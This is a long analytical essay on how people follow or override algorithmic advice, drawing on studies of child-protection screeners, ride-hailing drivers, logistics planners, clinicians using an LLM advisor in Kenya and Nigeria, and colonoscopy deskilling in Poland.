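Call screeners know many relevant things that the algorithm doesn't, including the allegation itself and sometimes the result of a very recent investigation. During the Allegheny fault, they also had records that had dropped out of the calculation. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' MBA task had only eight facts about each student, so they had little basis for improving on a good model. The laboratory finding that people can't recognize bad advice may therefore hold when they see the same evidence as the algorithm, but not when they know more.

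However, most of the bail judges overrode badly even though they could question defendants in person, so private information does not guarantee good overrides. Angelova and colleagues judged overrides by defendants' conduct after release, whereas much of the Allegheny evidence concerns how closely screeners' decisions matched the correct score. A screener whose decisions always matched that score could still miss a child in danger.

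The errors in Allegheny may also have been unusually easy to correct. A screener who had just read a long history of abuse reports would have reason to doubt a score as low as 4, even if she never suspected a software fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. Most of the errors were small, so a screener who followed the score would usually have been only slightly misled. A risk model can also fail when all its inputs are correct, for instance when a family with no record harms a child. The screener would then have reason to expect harm only if the caller gave her one.

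Screeners may also become less able to catch errors as the workforce changes. Many of the screeners working during Allegheny's fault had learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less-experienced workers' decisions at a child-abuse hotline were closer to the risk scores than those of senior workers who had done the job without a tool. The senior workers were also far more likely to recommend an investigation, so the study doesn't show which group made better decisions. But newer workers who rely on the score instead of the records would be less likely to notice another such fault.

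Allegheny County also changed the tool in November 2018, introducing a second version that was still in use when Cheng and colleagues published their study in 2022. This version includes a "low-risk protocol" under which some families are not investigated unless a supervisor overrides the default. During the fault, screeners faced no such default when deciding whether to investigate a family with a low score.

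## Drivers and planners given work recommendations

A driver who follows a recommendation about where to find passengers usually knows within the hour whether it paid, whereas a child-protection screener who closes a case may never learn whether the child was safe. Drivers also make these decisions often. A driver who gets five recommendations a shift will have responded to 30 after six shifts, more than the median of 28 decisions per person in the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed. Companies keep records of these decisions, so commercial work is a good place to study how people respond to advice they can check for themselves.

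### Why drivers refuse advice about where to wait

Ride-hailing drivers spend almost half of their working time cruising for passengers, according to research cited in *i-Rebalance* (2024). Some platforms therefore recommend where idle drivers should go. In *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the rollout of such recommendations on a large Asian platform, using detailed task records and driver surveys.

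The research reports two main reasons for refusal. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day, or when other drivers' actions contradicted it.

Following this kind of advice is hard to define. A driver might set off for the recommended place but pick up a passenger on the way, or arrive there an hour later for unrelated reasons. A rule that counts only prompt arrivals would treat the first case as a refusal, while a looser rule that allows late arrivals would treat the second as following the advice.

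Under either rule, the rate at which people follow recommendations measures agreement rather than influence, but the platform's records from before the rollout help separate the two. The figures below are invented.

| Recommended place | Driver went there before the rollout | Driver went there when advised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, where she has usually done well | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
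| Business park, where she has usually done badly | 10% | 25% | +15 points |

This driver follows the airport advice far more often, but the business park advice changes her behavior more. A lower rate of following advice that conflicts with experience therefore does not prove that the advice has less influence. The comparison with earlier records can also mislead if demand changed around the time of the rollout.

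The finding about peers is also hard to interpret, because drivers who make the same choice may be copying one another or reacting separately to the same conditions. Liu, Tang and colleagues call it herding, meaning that drivers imitate one another's choice of location, especially when they are uncertain. They cite economic research on informational cascades, in which people reasonably infer that others know something and can all end up copying the same mistake. Five cars leaving a hotel entrance may well mean that the guests have gone. But copying is riskier for drivers than for people choosing a restaurant, since every driver who joins the crowd leaves fewer passengers for the rest. No copying is needed, however, if a storm empties a district, since everyone who notices will ignore advice to go there.

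Drivers' memories of particular places made them resist conflicting advice, but Liu, Tang and colleagues found that greater driving experience and good results from the algorithm reduced herding and increased use of the advice. In the laboratory experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people lost confidence in a model after watching it perform. Participants in those experiments decided alone, so the experiments could not have detected herding.

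Some drivers refuse recommendations for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's accuracy. The platform's recommendations aimed to make the whole system efficient, which may not be best for an individual driver. Suppose a driver expects to earn $20 an hour where she is and $17 in a suburb where passengers are waiting too long. Moving would help the platform but lower her income, so she may refuse even if she believes the algorithm's predictions. In *i-Rebalance*, 99 drivers said whether they would accept such recommendations, and they were more willing when the expected income was higher.

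### A road closure and a bad trip

Suppose an app recommends that two drivers go to a stadium, and neither goes. One knows that the police have closed the road. The other went there last month, waited 40 minutes and earned nothing. The platform records both decisions as the same kind of override, but only the first driver has useful information that the algorithm lacks. The second gives one bad evening more weight than the thousands of trips behind the recommendation.

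A driver can learn very little about a recommendation from one bad trip, because earnings vary so much by chance. Suppose drivers average $22 an hour at the recommended place and $20 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of $8 in both. If earnings are roughly normally distributed and each hour is independent, a driver who tries each place for one hour has a 43% chance of earning less at the recommended one. After 25 hours in each, theChance that the recommended place has the lower average is still 19%. It falls to 4% after about 100 hours in each.

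Researchers need a series of decisions to tell the two drivers apart. If a road is closed, other drivers should refuse too, and the refusals should stop when it reopens. A refusal based on one bad evening is more likely to be limited to the driver who had it, and to continue. Researchers can also use earnings if they can compare drivers who refused with similar drivers who went. Over many decisions, well-informed refusals should earn drivers more than following the advice, and superstitious refusals should earn them less.

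The same person can make both kinds of refusal. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes three experiments on predicting demand by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025). Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction a constant weight, whether or not they had information that the algorithm lacked. A driver with this habit would follow the advice too closely on the day of the road closure and not closely enough on ordinary days. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from its prediction. A driver who knows that the app has no data on closures has a reason to overrule it about closures, but about little else.

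Some people who appear to refuse advice may not have paid attention to it. The platform's records don't distinguish a driver who never reads a recommendation from one who considers and rejects it. In the same issue, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) studied an app that warns customers when their bank balance is about to fall below zero. Many customers did nothing, though they had no reason to distrust the warning, and simpler notifications got more of them to respond.

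### Vending machines and the cost of following advice

For *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2021) ran a field experiment with a company that operates drink vending machines in Japan. He developed an algorithm that advised workers on which products to stock, but on average they were reluctant to follow it. According to a summary published by HKUST's business school (2022), the workers had incentives to increase sales, and they gave the extra work as their main reason for not following the advice.

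The incentives did not solve the problem, though a laboratory researcher might have expected them to. Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that participants estimating Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm when their pay depended on performance. Following the algorithm took those participants no extra effort, whereas someone has to drive to a vending machine and change its contents. If swapping a product takes 20 minutes and would add 50 cents to a worker's bonus, she can agree with the algorithm's forecast and sensibly leave the machine as it is. Ordering workers to follow an algorithm doesn't always work either, according to a later summary (HKUST, 2023).

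The workers became more willing to follow the advice once the algorithm used their own sales forecasts, possibly because people accept advice more readily when they have had a say in it. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, describing the algorithm as incorporating human expertise likewise increased reliance on it, especially among people on fixed pay. But including a worker's forecast may also change the advice. If the algorithm predicts that a drink will sell 40 cans and the worker predicts 60, an equal average is 50, which is closer to what she would have done anyway. Agreement could then rise even if the advice had no more influence than before. Her forecast might also have improved the advice, for example if she knew that a new office was about to open beside the machine.

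In comparisons without random assignment, workers also followed the advice more where sales were more volatile. This is a little surprising because Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) concluded from experiments that people reject algorithms in uncertain domains. Workers may welcome help when their own guesses are often wrong, though volatile products could differ from steady ones in other ways.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American chain of car-parts stores. Letting people adjust the forecasts behind the inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. Products with little sales history, where a person is likely to know something that isn't in the data, were among those that benefited most. By contrast, most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made their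 decisions worse by overriding the algorithm.

Kesavan and colleagues also found that forecast accuracy was not a good enough measure of success. Suppose an adjustment makes the forecasts for ten cheap parts slightly worse but prevents the store from running out of an expensive one. Average accuracy may fall while profit rises, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would wrongly think the adjustment was a mistake.

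### Planners after years with an AI system

Few studies follow people who have used the same advisor for years. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) is based on interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The transport company DB Schenker supported the research and provided access.

The experts could point out the system's flaws, but their trust in it had grown over time. This is more like the recovery that Leffrang and colleagues and Kahr and colleagues saw in experiments than the lasting rejection that the term "algorithm aversion" suggests. However, experts who gave up on the system may have left or moved to other work, and people's memories of how their trust developed are less reliable than measurements taken at the time.

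Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted trust because they made the system harder for the experts to understand and control. Even a real improvement can do this. Suppose a planner has learned that the system allows 40 minutes for loading at a depot where it takes 60, so she always adds 20. An update corrects the estimate to 60. If nobody tells her, she will add 20 again and plan for 80. She then has to relearn when to correct the system, and she may reasonably wonder what else has changed. Most laboratory studies can't detect this problem because the advisor stays the same throughout.

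The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct because they wanted to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a planner might reassign the most efficient route if the truck driver has already had several late nights. Like the Virginia judges who showed leniency to young defendants, she has an aim the algorithm doesn't include. Better predictions would not change her mind, but a system that took fatigue into account might. The interviews can't establish how often such overrides happened or what was lost as a result.

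### What quick feedback teaches

Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, measured how trust changed from day to day among 51 gig drivers in four American cities, who carried passengers or made deliveries for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. A tool recommended which hours to work and estimated what they would earn, based on past earnings in their city. The drivers used it on seven days within two weeks. Each day they received a schedule by email, worked whatever hours they liked, and then rated the tool.

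Drivers thought their earnings roughly matched the estimate on 49% of occasions, beat it on 23% and fell short on 28%. Trust, on a five-point scale, was higher when drivers thought their earnings at least matched the estimate. In the fitted model, this gap was 0.42 points on the first day for a given dollar difference between actual and estimated earnings, but it shrank by about 0.12 points a day and was gone by the fifth. Drivers may have learned to treat a disappointing day as bad luck, or the most disappointed drivers may have dropped out, since only 33 of the 51 completed all seven days.

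Some drivers saw a range of possible earnings instead of a single figure. The range increased their trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to do the opposite by drawing attention to the tool's errors. A driver told to expect between $90 and $160 has less reason to feel misled when she makes $100.

The study is less informative about reliance. Chen and colleagues counted a driver as relying on the tool if she didn't want to reduce or pause her use of it the next day and then completed that day's survey. This measure could include a driver who read every schedule but ignored it, and would exclude one who followed the schedule but forgot the survey.

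Even drivers get incomplete feedback. A driver who ignores a recommendation to go to the stadium and stays downtown never finds out what she would have earned there. But she can try the stadium tomorrow and risk only a slow hour. A judge can't release a defendant she considers dangerous just to test a risk score, and a clinician can't withhold a treatment she thinks a patient needs to check the software.

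For this reason, the finding that good results increase drivers' use of an algorithm may not apply in court, where a judge never sees evidence that a recommendation to detain someone was right. Clinicians get some feedback, but a patient may recover despite the wrong treatment or go to another hospital when the right treatment fails. Over years of use, a judge or clinician could gain or lose confidence in an advisor without much evidence of how good its advice is.

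Peer influence might carry over more easily because it doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. A new judge can see what her colleagues do with a risk score long before anyone knows whether they were right. Because she gets so little feedback of her own, she may have more reason than a driver to copy them and less chance of finding out that they were wrong.

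## Clinicians using a language-model advisor in Kenya and Nigeria

AI Consult uses a large language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and point out possible mistakes. Managers at Penda Health, a network of private primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, told each clinician how often she left its warnings unresolved. Clinicians might not have learned from patients' outcomes that they had ignored good advice, because most patients get better anyway.

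Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but no medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool and what changed. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who judged the clinicians' work. The company advised on the tool's development too, according to its own report, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

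### An advisor that clinicians had to ask

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, worked only on request. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose what she wanted checked and read the model's comments. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers found many cases in which a clinician had received correct, usable advice and not acted on it.

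*A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, by Obong'o and colleagues, covers consultations from February to October 2024 and draws on the views of 42 staff. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports on a later randomized trial and says that clinical officers felt the tool made them more thorough and left them in charge.

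*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported less reassuring results. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. In 62% of these encounters, clinicians left their notes unchanged after reading the advice. The model made a harmful recommendation in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. Some may have matched what the clinician already planned, but the figure gives little reason to think clinicians were filtering out bad advice.

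Penda's own earlier audit found nothing harmful in 99 outputs. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, as in the physicians' review, the chance that a sample of 99 would contain no harmful outputs is less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the tool had changed between the reviews.

### Alerts in the background

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that checks every visit. When a clinician moves on from a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o without the patient's name. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a checkmark, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still leave her plan unchanged.

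Penda at first considered checking the notes only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Participants in a judge-advisor experiment, by contrast, can revise an estimate without embarrassing themselves in front of anyone.

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda showed the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study includes 57 clinicians who saw the alerts and 49 who did not. For the second group, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown.

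### The "left in red" rate

If a clinician changes her plan after a red alert, the model checks it again and may return yellow or green. Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check was still red in at least one category.

The rate is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because clinicians also correct omissions on their own as they fill in the record. The silent alerts provided that comparison by showing how many visits ended in red when nobody saw a warning. They also helped separate changes in the clinicians from changes in the tool. Penda revised the model's instructions during the first month to reduce unnecessary alerts, which could have lowered the rate even if clinicians had ignored every alert. But the revisions would have lowered the rate in the silent group too.

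| Share of visits | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First check red, start of rollout | 45% | 45–50% |
| First check red, end of rollout | 35% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, start of rollout | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of rollout | 20% | about 40% |

In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who did not. Algorithm aversion is one possible cause, but there were also practical problems. The software was slow when many clinicians used it at once, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Korom and colleagues also describe an infant with low oxygen who died that month after the tool had raised several red alerts. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups were not yet reliably visible.

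A visit's final color was only a rough guide to treatment errors. Independent physicians who later reviewed a sample of visits found treatment errors in 68% of those with a final red for treatment, 54% of those with a yellow and 34% of those with a green. The color had no clear relation to errors in the choice of diagnostic tests.

### Coaching, champions and rankings

Penda's managers thought most of the red alerts were sound, so they began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. At each clinic, respected colleagues called peer champions explained how they used the tool and coached clinicians weekly. Managers encouraged clinicians to write their notes while the patient was in the room. They also told each clinician with alerts her left-in-red rate and which tenth of her peers she fell into, and many were surprised at how they compared.

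The left-in-red rate among clinicians with alerts then fell to 20%, while the silent group's rate stayed at about 40%. In the alert group, the clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to none, but clinicians with the highest rates saw them rise again toward the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had disengaged.

The campaign probably caused much of the change, but the study can't establish how much. Penda randomized the alerts but not the coaching, so every clinician with alerts got the coaching at about the same time. They were also getting faster software, better-tuned alerts and more practice. The coaching may also have improved care directly, since it included discussion of real cases. No group received coaching without alerts, so the study can't isolate that effect. Still, use doesn't necessarily grow with time alone. *Prospective evaluation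 of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports that adoption fell steadily over four weeks in an emergency-department pilot.

The rankings also meant that ignoring an alert could hurt a Penda clinician's reputation, so she might comply even with an alert she doubted. In Weitzner's model, by contrast, workers sometimes override an algorithm to protect their reputations.

### Did clinicians learn from the alerts?

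The share of visits with a red first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with alerts but did not fall in the silent group. At the end of the rollout, the groups differed by 10 to 15 points on the first check and by about 20 points on the last, so at least half of the final difference was already present at the first check.

Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. An alert early in a visit could also improve what the clinician wrote in later sections, but the decline appeared even in the history-taking sections, which come first.

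The clinicians still had the tool and knew the model was about to check their work, so this is not evidence of a skilling effect. They may have become better at medicine or at writing notes that the model would accept. Their typical note grew from about 500 to 600 characters during the rollout. Notes in the silent group also grew, from about 400 to 490 characters, and one clinician noticed a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool.

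### Fewer errors in the notes

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, though their two groups add up to 39,579. The table shows how much less often clinicians with alerts made errors than those without.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
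|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choice of tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (not significant) | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (not significant) | 13% fewer |

Korom and colleagues take the larger reductions after February as evidence that the coaching worked. But a rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives p-values of about 0.07 for the change in the treatment effect and 0.18 for the change in the diagnosis effect. The left-in-red rate is stronger evidence that clinicians' behavior changed.

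The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a short commentary, warns that the high starting rates and unusual measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the result. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But random disagreement would normally hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

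A more serious problem is that the physicians judged care from notes that the tool was designed to improve. If a clinician has always asked about allergies but starts recording the answers only after an alert, the physicians would see fewer errors even though she treats her patients as before. This may help explain why history-taking, which is judged almost entirely on what the clinician wrote down, improved the most.

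All the clinicians with alerts who answered a survey said the tool improved the care they gave, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. Only 63% of those with alerts responded, and the most enthusiastic were probably more likely to. Despite this praise, clinicians as a group still ended a fifth of visits with a red alert showing. As in the laboratory, what people said about the advisor was a poor guide to how often they followed its advice.

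### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested whether the alerts helped patients. It ran from April 22 to July 16, 2025, and randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 with alerts and 51 without. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool but had no role in the trial.

Researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers saw alerts and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. Adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

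The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one, and an odds ratio below 1 favors the alerts. The raw counts give a ratio of 1.08, which slightly favors the group without alerts, while the adjusted ratio favors the alerts. Neither result is statistically significant.

The probable reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the alert group and 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there can look worse even if its officers do better at every clinic. The invented figures below show how.

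| Treatment failures | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The officers with alerts do better at both clinics but worse overall, because most of their patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. Comparing officers within each clinic removes this problem. The trial's analysis also allowed for differences between officers, so that one busy officer with many failures would not dominate the result.

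The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model and on only 196 failures across 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues found that the estimate favored the alerts at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average of all of them. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

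### Control clinicians who had already used the tool

The trial began four days after the rollout ended, in the same network of clinics. PATH (2025), the trial's non-profit sponsor, had announced the trial on March 11, while the rollout was still running. Agweyu and colleagues describe their own randomization, in blocks of four, six or eight officers, so the trial apparently did not reuse Penda's earlier division of its staff. But they don't report how many officers in each trial group had seen alerts during the rollout.

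If officers were assigned to new groups without regard to their old ones, roughly half of each new group would have just spent up to 11 weeks with the alerts. The control group would then mix officers who had never seen the alerts with officers who had just lost them. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the trial would compare two mixtures, and its result would not cleanly estimate either the immediate effect or the global effect.

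The direction of the resulting error depends on how the alerts had affected the officers. Suppose officers who had used the alerts still produced a first red check in 35% of visits, and the others did so in 45%. A control group split evenly between the two would average 40%, so it would already show half of the improvement the trial was designed to detect. If officers had instead come to depend on the alerts and did worse without them, the trial would exaggerate the benefit. Agweyu and colleagues could check for either effect by comparing control officers who had used the alerts with those who had not.

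Other contact between the groups could have had a similar effect. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases, and a software error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool.

### Better notes without measurably better outcomes

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits and gave higher ratings to notes from officers with alerts than to notes from those without. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with alerts for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

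Most of the trial's more specific measures did not improve. Officers with alerts were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, to diagnose high blood pressure or to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed real differences. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, which is more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

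Better decisions could have little effect on treatment failure because so few patients get worse. If officers' mistakes caused half of all failures and the alerts prevented 13% of those, in line with the reduction in treatment errors during the rollout, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and detecting a much smaller one would require far more patients. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

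Patients' behavior after a visit is also an imperfect measure of the quality of their care. In the rollout, patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). A patient who wants an antibiotic for a cold may try another clinic if she doesn't get one.

Officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Across all 1,000, officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 (71.6%) of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so the panel must have judged at least 521 of the other 805 decisions (65%) unjustified.

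The trial introduced no incentives to use the tool, whereas the rollout used coaching and rankings. The trial is therefore a better test of what happens when a clinic installs an advisor without promoting its use. It may underestimate what the advisor could do with persistent management, but the trial and the rollout measured compliance too differently to show how much difference the coaching made.

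The panel's verdict also depends on whether physicians can judge an override from notes. An officer might have rejected advice to order a test because the patient couldn't afford it, without recording why. The reviewers had also just read advice they mostly considered good, which may have made any departure from it look like a mistake.

### Nigerian care plans checked against the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language-model advisor with 21 community health workers and 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The study used the judge-advisor procedure with real patients. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan, read the model's comments, and then wrote a second plan, which could be the same as the first.

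A physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient without using either plan, then rated both plans without being told which one the health worker had written with the model's help. Patients were also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia when relevant to their symptoms and age. The researchers could compare the plans with both the test results and the judgment of a physician who had examined the patient.

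The advice led the health workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their test orders for 33%. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced that share by only about one percentage point, which is not statistically significant. The revised plans left out needed medicines slightly less often, but the health workers ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

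The laboratory results were also mixed. After reading the advice, health workers canceled 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the advice was to confirm a positive test before giving treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The advice also led to 27 more anemia tests, only one of which was positive. About 11% of the patients screened for the study had anemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases.

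Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to classify whether each recommendation would move the plan closer to the physician's or further from it. About half would have moved it closer and a third further away. The table shows the rates at which health workers followed each kind, calculated from the study's averages.

| Type of recommendation | Followed when it brought the plan closer | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
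|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All types | 37% | 34% |

Abaluck and colleagues conclude that health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which recommendations to follow. The overall figures support this, but health workers did show some skill with prescriptions and advice for patients. The overall figure in the first column is lower because many of the helpful recommendations concerned the record of symptoms and examinations, which health workers rarely changed. The laboratory claim that people can't tell good advice from bad therefore fits their decisions about tests better than their decisions about medicines. All of these figures rest on the assumption that the physician's plan was correct, which may not always have been true.

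Three academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 patients, again without being told which plans the model had influenced. By their ratings, the advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. By the ratings of the physicians who had treated these patients, the reduction was only 4 points and was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic physicians may have better understood the long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have known that some patients were unlikely to keep taking their medicine.

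Either explanation matters for Penda, because its reviewers also worked from notes. If an advisor looks more useful to someone reading notes than to someone who has met the patient, the reductions in errors during the rollout and the better ratings in the trial may both be exaggerated. The panel may also have judged officers who rejected an alert too harshly.

The Nigerian results don't transfer directly to Penda, however. The health workers knew that their plans would never be used to treat anyone, so they may have considered the advice less carefully than Penda's clinicians did. Their advisor commented on every plan and suggested almost four changes per patient, whereas Penda's showed pop-ups only for serious concerns. Each health worker saw only 25 to 40 patients, compared with about 400 visits per clinician in Penda's rollout. The health workers had also been trained to adopt only the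 advice they agreed with, while Penda's managers urged clinicians to act on the alerts for most of the rollout.

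## Endoscopists after the AI is switched off

Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from the alerts, but only while they still had them. A short experiment can't answer the separate question of whether months of using an advisor change how people decide without it. The best-known field study of this question is about colonoscopy.

An endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining as she draws it back. The AI marks possible polyps on the live video, and she decides whether each one is a polyp and whether to remove it.

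A common measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients. If 40% of her patients have adenomas and she finds at least one in 70% of them, her rate is 28%. If only 32% of her next patients have adenomas, her rate falls to 22.4%, even though she still finds at least one in 70% of the patients who have them.

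### Four Polish centers before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four endoscopy centers in Poland that began using AI between November 25 and December 14, 2021. The centers were taking part in a randomized trial of AI in cancer screening, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies of patients who came for diagnosis rather than screening, using those from about three months before the AI arrived and those from AI-free days in the three months after. The study period ran from September 8, 2021 to March 9, 2022. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the AI arrived, while endoscopists were getting used to it.

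The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

| | Before AI arrived | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found an adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centers, and the decline remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

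But the fall was uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the women account for about two-thirds of the total fall. Rates also fell most at the two centers where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a rate that was high partly by luck drops back toward the average.

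### From a lower detection rate to lost skill

The conclusion that the AI deskilled these endoscopists rests on three assumptions, all open to doubt: that they missed more adenomas than before, that using the AI caused this, and that they had lost skill rather than, say, concentration.

The detection rate may have fallen because the patients changed, rather than because the endoscopists missed more adenomas. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, which freed the centers to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for both, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and detection can depend heavily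 on the reason. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, reports that endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those with symptoms.

The detection rate with AI also suggests that the patients changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the rate by about 8 points. If the patients and the endoscopists' skill had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rate both with and without AI. This evidence isn't decisive, because endoscopists who had lost skill might also do worse with the AI on, and the fall from 28.4% to 25.3% is not statistically significant after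 adjustment.

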